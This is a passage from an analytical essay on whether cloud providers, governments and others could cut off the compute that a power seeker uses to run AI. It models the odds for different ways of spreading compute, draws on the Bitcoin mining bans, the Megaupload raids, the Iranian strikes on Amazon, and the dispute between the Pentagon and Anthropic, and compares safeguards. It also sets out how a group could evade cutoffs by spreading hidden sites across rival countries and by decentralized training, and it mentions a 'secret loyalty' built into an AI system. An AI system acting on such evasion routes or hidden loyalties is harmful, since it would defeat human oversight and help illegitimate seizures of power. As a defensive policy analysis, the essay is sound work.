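- Four sites, any two enough: 0.64 × 0.66 ≈ 42%

| Risks included | One site | Four sites, any two enough | Four sites, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | 70% | 92% | 24% |
| Plus a common cause | 49% | 64% | 17% |
| Plus discovery | 44% | 42% | 11% |

In the last row, spreading is slightly riskier than using one site. With the other numbers unchanged, four sites are safer than one only if the chance of discovery is below about 8.6% per site.

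The group could do better by renting the same 200,000 chips at two sites, either of which would be enough alone. Before counting the other risks, it would keep at least one site 91% of the time, almost as often as with four. It would also have only two sites to hide. Its overall chance would be 0.91 × 0.7 × 0.81 ≈ 52%. This assumes a larger site is no easier to discover, which may be wrong.

### Which work can continue after losing a site?

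Inference is easy to divide because each copy of a model works separately. If a ruler ran a quarter of the government's AI officials in each of four countries and lost one site, the rest could continue, as long as the records they needed were also stored elsewhere.

Training is harder to divide. In the usual method, data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step, the sites combine their changes so that all the copies match. A site that drops out delays the others, at least until engineers or software remove it from the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that developers have traditionally connected the chips with a very fast network inside a single cluster.

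Long distances alone don't prevent this kind of training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites would need to exchange model updates in less than a quarter of a second, making the run at most 5% longer. A signal would cross the whole network in about 24 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

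The amount of data would be a bigger problem for a group that wanted to train across an ocean. The plan needs links that carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. The group could connect sites in neighbouring countries with new fibre on land, but it would need permission to lay it. Even inside one country, Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses where they could get enough power, because long links add engineering work and things that can fail.

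### Training with slower links

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites in the original experiments could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. But going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing about a third of the training compute.

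A newer version lets sites continue without waiting for each other. A program collects changes from whichever sites are available, combines them and sends back an updated model. It can continue with just one site, and a site that has been offline can catch up and rejoin. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

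The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. A conventional run that could remove broken machines spent 58% of its time on useful work. Dividing the run into eight independent parts raised this to 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the simulated failures scored about as well as a conventionally trained one.

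If these results hold for much larger models, training could move from the "all needed" column of the table towards the "any two enough" column. A run that lost two of four equal sites could continue, but the remaining work would take about twice as long. A ruler with years to spare might accept that delay, but it would be much worse for a developer trying to stay ahead of a competitor.

We can roughly check whether the method could work across borders for a trillion-parameter model. Some versions of DiLoCo send four bits for each parameter:

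- 1 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits
- 4 trillion bits ÷ 5 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- 800 seconds ÷ 5 seconds per step = 160 steps between exchanges

That is well below the 500 steps in the original experiments, so an international link might be fast enough. But a trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than the one Google trained across four regions, and none of these experiments involved hostile governments. Most of the simulated failures also removed chips only temporarily, whereas a host that seized a site might keep it permanently.

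Long interruptions seem to do more harm than short ones. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites training a tiny model (22,000 parameters) over unreliable links. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges, the model's final error rose by about 0.8%, too little to distinguish from chance. When each site missed between a fifth and a quarter of them, the error rose by about 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long. In a short test with a 70-million-parameter language model, the effect of missing a fifth of the exchanges was only about 2%. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a method that lets the sites' copies of the model match only approximately tolerated communication failures better than the original method.

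Newer kinds of training are easier to spread across locations because they include a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The attempts can happen almost anywhere. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used more than 800 machines or clusters to generate attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model. Generating them took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights.

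A group that tried to train over the ordinary internet would still struggle to collect enough chips. Epoch AI found that, as of December 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the leading models. INTELLECT-1, one of the largest, used 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/300 of outside estimates for GPT-4. The compute used in these projects was growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up with the leading developers this decade.

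Training in several countries also puts the weights at greater risk. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, each site has a full copy of the model, so a group using four countries gives four governments a chance to steal it. Police could also seize the computers running the syncer, and the sites would then be unable to combine their work until the group started a replacement elsewhere.

### Four countries with one owner

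Google's four training sites were far apart, but Google ran all of them. Microsoft also joins its AI data centers around the world through a private network that can carry 400 terabits a second, according to a Microsoft executive quoted in Lockwood's notes on training across several clusters. Spreading compute across one company's sites protects a tenant from a local power failure, but not from the company that owns them.

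Four regions of an American cloud share one control plane and one home government, even if each region is in a different country. The table shows who could stop all of a group's sites with one decision.

| Location | Provider | Who could stop everything |
|---|---|---|
| Four countries | One American cloud company | The company or the US government |
| Four countries | Four American cloud companies | The US government |
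| One country | Four companies from different countries | The host government |
| Four countries | A local company in each | Nobody directly, although the US government could withhold new chips from all four |

We can add this to the model by moving most of the risk from the individual sites to their shared owner. Suppose that the chance of a local cutoff is only 10%, but the chance of a common cause is 46%. A group with one site does exactly as well as before, while a group with four loses most of its advantage:

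- One site: 0.9 × 0.54 ≈ 49%
- Four sites, any two enough: 0.996 × 0.54 ≈ 54%

Under the earlier assumptions, four sites survived 64% of the time. The group now pays for twice as many chips as it needs to raise the survival rate by only about five percentage points, before counting the extra risk of discovery.

Using a local company in each country removes much of the shared risk, but this is realistic mainly for small groups. A group that needed 50,000 chips at each site would have trouble avoiding the large American companies. Any group would also have to negotiate with four sets of executives, any of whom might ask what the chips were for or talk to their government.

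### Bitcoin miners in China and Kazakhstan

Bitcoin mining is a precedent for governments cutting off compute that many people run in many countries. Mining machines use specialised chips to guess numbers, and a correct guess earns new coins. Each machine guesses separately and needs only a fairly slow connection, so mining is as easy to divide among machines as inference is.

In June 2021, China's government banned Bitcoin mining. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 34.3% that month to zero in July, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The network's computing power fell to a low of 57 quintillion guesses a second on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 194 quintillion, close to its level before the ban, and in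 February 2022 it reached a new record.

The Bitcoin network recovered in about six months, mainly because miners moved their machines abroad and other miners expanded. The American share of mining rose from 21.8% in June to 35.4% in August. Bitcoin kept working throughout because the remaining machines were in countries that didn't share China's objection to mining.

China's ban was also less complete than it first appeared. The estimated Chinese share jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped. Their estimates rely on where miners seem to connect from, which miners can disguise by sending their traffic through another country. Many had also divided their machines among small, scattered sites and used electricity from outside the public grid.

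Large sites are easier to discover than small ones, though the model gives every site the same chance of discovery. A large site uses a lot of power, which makes it much more conspicuous than a cluster of a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a survey that draws on public information, had identified 86 sites by September 2026 that held about 44% of the world's AI compute. If dividing a cluster into four reduced the chance of discovery from 10% to 3% per site, spreading would again be safer in the model. But finding a data center doesn't reveal what its tenants are doing, so a plot at a large site can be harder to detect than the site itself.

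Many of the miners who left China moved to Kazakhstan, which had 18.1% of the world's mining by August 2021. The new machines further strained an electricity system already short of power. On 5 January 2022, during violent protests, the country's largest telecoms company shut down the internet, apparently on the president's orders. Fortune (2022) reported that about 12% of Bitcoin's computing power disappeared within hours.

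Kazakhstan's government cut off the internet to stop protesters from communicating, and miners lost their connections as a side effect. The effect on the world network was brief. CoinDesk's *Major Mining Pools’ Bitcoin Hashrate Nears Recovery* (2022) shows that the computing power of the biggest mining groups fell by 11% but was only about 2% below its earlier level by 10 January, when the internet was partly restored. Later that month, the authorities cut off miners' electricity until 31 January, a miner told Forkast.

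| Event | National share before | National share after | Recovery of the world network |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's ban, June 2021 | 34.3% in June | 0% reported in July and August, 22.3% in September | About six months |
| Kazakhstan's internet and power cuts, January 2022 | 18.1% in August 2021 | 13.2% in January 2022 | Most of the internet loss within five days |

A miner who moved everything from China to Kazakhstan could have lost access twice in about seven months. The network as a whole did much better because it was spread across many countries at once.

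A group seeking power would probably find it harder to recover than Bitcoin did. Miners could ship their machines abroad without an American export licence, which a group moving advanced AI chips might need. Bitcoin also has no leader whose arrest would stop the network. And a six-month recovery would be too slow for a ruler whose ministries couldn't work without the missing machines.

### The Megaupload raids

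Megaupload was a file-sharing site with about 50 million visitors a day. Its founder, Kim Dotcom, lived in New Zealand, and his company was based in Hong Kong. Network Computing's *Megaupload Execs Had Thing For Bling, Indictment Shows* reports that Megaupload rented 525 servers in Virginia from one company and 630 in the Netherlands from another, as well as machines elsewhere.

American prosecutors accused Megaupload of making money from pirated films, music and software. On 19 January 2012, police carried out more than 20 search warrants in the United States and eight other countries, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges Leaders of Megaupload with Widespread Online Copyright Infringement* (2012). They targeted servers in Virginia, Washington, the Netherlands and Canada on the same day. A court ordered the seizure of 18 web addresses, police in Auckland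 arrested Dotcom and three colleagues, and the site went offline everywhere.

Megaupload operated in several countries, but this did not protect it because their governments agreed to act together. It may even have made prosecution easier, since the servers in Virginia gave American prosecutors a connection to a company otherwise run from New Zealand and Hong Kong. Each new host country can bring its own laws, courts and police into a case, and any of them can ask the others for help.

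Renting also left evidence outside the company's control. Prosecutors traced at least $9 million in PayPal transfers to the Dutch hosting company. In the United States, police carried out their warrants at premises belonging to Megaupload's hosting companies, Carpathia and Cogent, according to a letter from the U.S. Attorney's Office (2012). They therefore didn't have to find a secret building or get Dotcom to let them in.

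The governments needed time to prepare. The FBI had started working with New Zealand a year before the raids, according to Managing IP's *US authorities act against Megaupload*. They could wait because Megaupload was a public website whose operators expected to stay in business, but a short coup might be over before governments were ready to act.

The case fits the model's discovery step quite well. Once investigators knew enough about the business, they could shut all of it down in one day. Dotcom then fought extradition for more than a decade, but that didn't bring back the site. If one of Megaupload's hosts had been in a country that refused to cooperate, some of its servers might have stayed online, though the company would still have lost its leaders and web addresses.

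### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon already divides each region of its cloud into zones, normally at least three. Each zone is one or more separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. If a fire or power failure disables one zone, customers can use the others.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE region and one zone in Bahrain went offline. Several large Emirati banks and Careem, a taxi and delivery app, had disruptions.

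Amazon's design works well when failures are independent. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.03%, or less than once in 3,000 years. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy attacks several zones on purpose. The risks to the two countries weren't independent either, because both host American forces and both were within Iran's range. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon handled work for the American military there.

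Amazon told customers to restore their systems from backups and move out of the Middle East, to regions such as Europe or the United States. Some government agencies, banks and health care providers had to wait for local services to recover because rules required them to keep their data inside the country (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). A ruler who required all government data to stay in the country, perhaps to keep it away from foreign courts, would have the same problem.

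The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). By then it was reporting damage to several zones in Bahrain, more than its multi-zone services could withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

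So spreading compute protected customers from the attack if they used places Iran wasn't attacking. As in the earlier cutoffs, it also helped that they were mostly moving ordinary cloud services rather than large AI clusters.

### Why the UAE wants to divide its campus

Sources told Reuters that the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus after Iran's attacks would probably spread it across the country instead of keeping it on one 26-square-kilometre site. The first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster, would stay where it is, with more protection against air attacks.

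Officials are also considering putting systems with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried in September, describes plans for drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, and backup power and cooling. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was going as planned and that its details were under continuous review.

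Dividing the campus makes sense as a defence against missiles because Iran would have to hit more targets to stop the same amount of computing, although the UAE would also have more places to defend. After an attack, most inference could move to the remaining sites if they had spare chips. Training could probably continue across the network too. A signal would take only about 1.5 milliseconds to travel even between sites 300 kilometres apart, and the government could lay the fibre without asking another country.

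The new plan would do much less to protect a tenant from a deliberate cutoff, because the Emirati and American governments would have the same powers over every site as they had over the single campus.

### When is it worth spreading?

The model can be adjusted for groups in different situations. The numbers in this table are also invented, and each site still has a 30% chance of a separate cutoff.

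| Situation | Common cause | Discovery, per site | One site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group running inference under rival governments | 10% | 3% | 61% | 73% |
| Small group hiding from governments that cooperate | 30% | 20% | 39% | 26% |
| Ruler openly using AI officials | 30% | None | 49% | 64% |
| Developer openly training a model that needs every site | 30% | None | 49% | 17% |

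The first group benefits most clearly, and its situation is the closest to Bitcoin mining. It could run an open-weight model on a few hundred chips in each of several countries whose governments distrust each other. If one government discovered the group and closed its local cluster, the others might ignore its requests for help, or even protect the group because it was causing trouble for a rival.

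The same group would probably be safer with fewer sites if the governments share intelligence and arrest suspects for each other. A spare cluster in Canada would help it little if a warrant in Virginia leads to arrests in Auckland. A small group may not need a second country, because it could buy a thousand chips and keep them in its own building.

The ruler doesn't have to worry about discovery, since everyone already knows that AI runs the ministries. Spreading compute across countries helps protect the ruler against a cutoff by any one host, but it also lets several foreign governments each interrupt part of the state's work. Each could ask for money or political favours in return for keeping its share running.

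A developer that needs one very large training run has the least reason to spread its compute across several countries. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo may eventually let training continue after a site is cut off, but the developer would still lose that site's chips and fall behind competitors who kept theirs. It could instead train the model in the safest country available and send copies elsewhere for inference. The copies would keep working if the training site were cut off, but the developer would then struggle to develop a better model.

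## Would those who can cut off access do it in time?

The model of spreading compute gives each site a fixed chance of a cutoff, as if cutoffs were accidents. In practice somebody has to decide on one, and may hesitate until it no longer matters. A provider or government that could stop a power seeker would have to get through five steps:

1. Notice what the group is doing.
2. Judge that it is illegitimate.
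3. Have the authority to act.
4. Accept the cost.
5. Carry out the cutoff while the group still needs the compute.

Suppose that a provider has a 70% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of then deciding to act, and a 60% chance of acting in time once it has decided:

- 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21%

Deciding covers steps two to four. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51%. The 80% figure is invented, but it isn't especially pessimistic.

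Suppose that three parties, such as the provider, the host state and the home state, could each stop the group alone. If they notice and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts in time is 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%. But they may all learn of the plot from the same newspaper, in which case either all of them notice or none does. Once warned, each has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of acting in time. They may also all wait for Washington to say whether a new government is lawful, in which case they all make the same decision.

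| What the three parties share | Calculation | Chance that at least one acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.79³ | 51% |
| The same warning | 0.7 × (1 − 0.7³) | 46% |
| The same warning and the same decision | 0.7 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) | 33% |
| Everything, including the delay | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 21% |

Noticing the misuse and deciding how to respond probably take longer than cutting off access. Microsoft took about three years to notice what Unit 8200 was doing and seven weeks to decide what to do about it, but disabling the services can't have taken long.

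### Why a provider might hesitate

A provider may hesitate to cut off a tenant partly because it would lose the rent until it found other customers. At late November 2026 rates, a ruler renting 100,000 chips would pay about $800 million a month.

A provider probably has less to fear from lawsuits by ordinary customers, since its standard terms protect it well, but a government with a contract like Nimbus could claim penalties. If the coup succeeded, the new rulers might also control the courts that heard the claim and the police in the city where the provider's staff live.

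A provider also has to consider how a cutoff would affect people who have done nothing wrong. The ruler's AI might pay pensions and book hospital appointments from the same account it uses to track opponents. The provider could try to close only the police's part of the account, but first it would have to find out which machines did what. Executives would also know that they would be blamed for stopping pension payments by mistake, but if they waited and the coup succeeded, most people would blame the plotters.

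Doubt about who is the lawful government could cause the longest delay. In Niger, soldiers detained the elected president on 26 July 2023. The United States paused some aid in August but didn't formally call the takeover a coup until 10 October. American law restricts aid after a military coup, and the United States wanted to keep its troops in Niger. A provider that waited for the formal decision would have served the new rulers for 76 days.

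South Korea's crisis of December 2024 ended much sooner. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening and sent soldiers to the parliament. He was the elected president and the constitution allows martial law in some emergencies, so a cloud company's lawyers would have struggled at first to say whether his orders were lawful. Parliament voted against him within three hours, which would have given them a clear answer. He backed down about three hours later, so even a quick provider would have had only that time to act.

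### When the power seeker controls the switch

A more serious problem is that the person seeking power may also be the one who decides whether to cut off access. The chief executive of a company that owns its chips can leave them on. The company's terms of service would not prevent this, because the company itself enforces them.

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they may be forced to reverse the decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, in a dispute unrelated to seizing power. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. The staff's support decided the matter, so a chief executive whose staff opposed him would be much less likely to keep his job. But a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the directors, and one who has given the engineers' work to loyal AI has fewer employees who could oppose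 him.

A head of state can try to stop a provider from cutting off access by ordering it to keep the machines running or by punishing it for refusing. The best recent evidence of what such pressure can achieve comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The dispute tested what a government can force an unwilling supplier to do, although neither side was trying to seize power and Anthropic supplied a model rather than chips.

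### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

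Anthropic refused, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

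The Pentagon's stated fear was that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The warning came in a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

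The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and couldn't see what users typed into it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could have declined to supply new models, but the copies already in use would have kept working.

Hegseth's order to contractors could have harmed Anthropic more than Anthropic could have harmed the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between doing business with the military and with Anthropic. Anthropic still rents from all three, but the episode suggests how a government could use its buying power to restrict a company's access to compute without a law that mentions compute.

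### How the courts ruled

Two courts ruled on the government's actions and came to different conclusions, partly because they were applying different laws.

| Government action | What happened to it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic across federal agencies | Judge Rita Lin in California blocked it on 27 August | Blocked, though appeals could take years |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in the same ruling | The same |
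| Designation under an older law on military systems | Lin set it aside | The same |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law | The appeals court in Washington upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | The government apparently dropped it, according to Lawfare | Never tested |

The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that officials had punished it for criticising them in public. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

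The 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority applied it to "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended, whatever their motives. The judges acknowledged Anthropic's statement that it had no kill switch, but reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

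Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

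### What the government could and couldn't force

The government didn't get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, but it did make refusing very expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government had less need to compel Anthropic because it could buy from other companies. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

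A ruler who met resistance from one supplier could do the same if the others were willing. But large clusters are harder to replace than models, so a ruler who needed 100,000 chips would probably rely more on compulsion.

The ban also showed how quickly officials obey a clear order. The federal purchasing agency and the government's personnel office suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. A judge found the ban unlawful six months later. This suggests that officials would at first obey a ruler in office, and that cutting off his compute would require people to disobey him.

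The Pentagon gave itself much longer, up to 180 days, to remove Claude from its systems. Trump warned Anthropic to be helpful during this period or face "major civil and criminal consequences". The government wanted to end the relationship on a date it chose, which suggests that an immediate cutoff would have hurt it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, sets out the main powers in Title I, the part that Hegseth was probably threatening to use:

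- **Priority.** The president can make a company fill a government order before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
- **Compelled acceptance.** The president can make a company take an order that it is able to fill.
- **Allocation.** The president can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Korean War.

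Rozenshtein thinks a lot depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The Pentagon could have argued that Claude without the two restrictions was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product, and either side might have won. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order would also have raised the question of whether the government was forcing a company to express views it rejects.

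By the same reasoning, rented compute is an easier target for a government order, because a cloud company already rents out chips and wouldn't have to do anything new to keep renting them to a ministry. The regulations normally let a company reject a government order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms, and a provider could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. But the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, can override that objection. A provider that wanted to suspend a president's account could therefore receive an order to keep it open, with criminal penalties for disobeying.

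The act could also help a government stop a private group seeking power. If the group had rented most of a provider's chips, the president could order the provider to serve the government first, leaving the group with whatever remained.

Several limits would make the act less useful to a president trying to hold on to power. It covers only national defence. A president whose term had ended would have no authority to use it, although a provider might want a court to confirm this before disobeying. The government's power to take property under the act expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president could therefore use the act to order Amazon to run its machines, but not to seize them.

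According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using Title I the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That would probably be easy to argue for AI chips when they are in short supply. A House committee has approved a bill that would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so this requirement would do little to restrain a determined president.

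Congress has more control over the act's expiry date. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as part of a temporary funding law that the president signed in early September. Congress let the act lapse for some weeks in late 2025, but has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, so another extension seems likely.

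No court has decided whether these powers cover a leading AI model, and experts warn that nobody has tested them on one (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without an order, though Hegseth's threat didn't change Anthropic's. We don't know how much it influenced other suppliers, several of which had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms before he made it.

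### Who else could act?

A power seeker who can cut off access may still be stopped by others who can do the same. If one of the three parties in the earlier calculation is the power seeker, the other two have a 1 − 0.79² ≈ 38% chance of stopping the attempt, compared with 51% for all three. A chief executive who keeps his machines on still needs electricity and a government that tolerates him, while a president who controls the government still needs companies and their staff. The greatest danger is that the chief executive and the president work together, since each could remove the main threat to the other.

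Staff can refuse orders or leak information. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That shows some willingness to speak up, but signing a brief is much safer than switching off computers that a president is using.

Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but they don't always do so. The appeals court in Washington took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. It explained that the company risked losing money, but that a suspension would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. A ruler who claimed to be facing a military emergency might get similar deference at first. The court's full decision came more than six months after Anthropic filed its case, and most coups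 would have succeeded or failed by then.

Foreign governments are a strong check on a ruler whose compute is abroad, but most of the world's AI compute is probably inside the United States, so they are a weak check on an American president. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and could refuse to supply new ones, but that would take years to have much effect.

A cutoff may also prevent an attempt without anybody carrying it out. Suppose that a plotter will go ahead only with at least a 60% chance of success, and that the plan would have an 80% chance if nobody interfered. Suppose too that any timely cutoff would ruin it:

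- One party with a 21% chance of acting in time: 0.8 × 0.79 ≈ 63%, so the plotter goes ahead.
- Three independent parties: 0.8 × 0.49 ≈ 39%, so the plotter doesn't.

Three parties can thus deter the plotter even though each would probably fail to act. This works only if the plotter knows about them and judges the odds sensibly, and people who attempt coups are often overconfident. A patient plotter might also first remove others' ability to cut off access, perhaps by buying chips or replacing any supplier that seemed likely to object. A power seeker in office could argue that a supplier which might withhold its product is a security risk. The Pentagon's lawyers won on that argument after it excluded Anthropic, though the Pentagon also had other reasons for the exclusion.

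### Which safeguards would help?

The steps from noticing to acting give a rough way to compare safeguards. The table shows the effect of improving each part of the original example.

| Improvement | One party | Three independent parties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 51% |
| Noticing rises from 70% to 90% | 27% | 61% |
| Acting in time rises from 60% to 90% | 32% | 68% |
| Deciding rises from 50% to 80% | 34% | 71% |
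| All three | 65% | 96% |

Forethought recommends that AI developers share information about how they use their compute, which should help outsiders notice a secret project. If a developer reported that a tenth of its chips were running work that nobody could explain, its directors and regulators would know to ask about it. It would be safer to send these reports to the legislature as well as the president's officials, because reports that went only to those officials would do nothing to expose a plot by the president. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training, but that duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

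Sharing information also does little for the other steps. A provider and a government could speed up the decision by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. Their contract might say that the provider will suspend police and surveillance services if the country's highest court rules that the government is holding power unlawfully. The provider's executives would then have less to decide and less reason to fear a lawsuit. But a ruler could still pack the court first, and many honest governments would refuse to give a foreign company such a right.

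Suppliers could also build the limits into the AI, so that they don't have to notice a violation themselves. Forethought argues that a leader acting alone can't remove terms of service that are technically enforced. Anthropic's two restrictions weren't technically enforced. After the September ruling, building such limits into a model for the Pentagon might give the government grounds to exclude the supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the full court adopts Henderson's narrower reading, openly stated limits would be much safer for suppliers.

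Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several providers. This protects against a secret loyalty that one developer has built into its systems, and it gives more companies a chance to object, but it can make each objection less effective. Suppose a ruler buys from three providers, any one of which could run everything. The ruler then loses access only if all three cut it off. If each has the 21% chance of doing so in time from the original example, there is a 51% chance that at least one does, but only a 0.21³ ≈ 0.9% chance that all three do.

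A government could instead divide the work so that each provider is essential, perhaps with one running the AI for the police, another for the army and a third for paying salaries. A ruler would then need all three to cooperate, and the 51% figure would apply. But each company could also disrupt a lawful government's work, through a fault, a commercial dispute or an order from a foreign government. Providers that can replace one another would make more sense for pensions and hospitals, where reliability matters most. The case for dividing the work is stronger for the police and armed forces, where a ruler could do the most harm.
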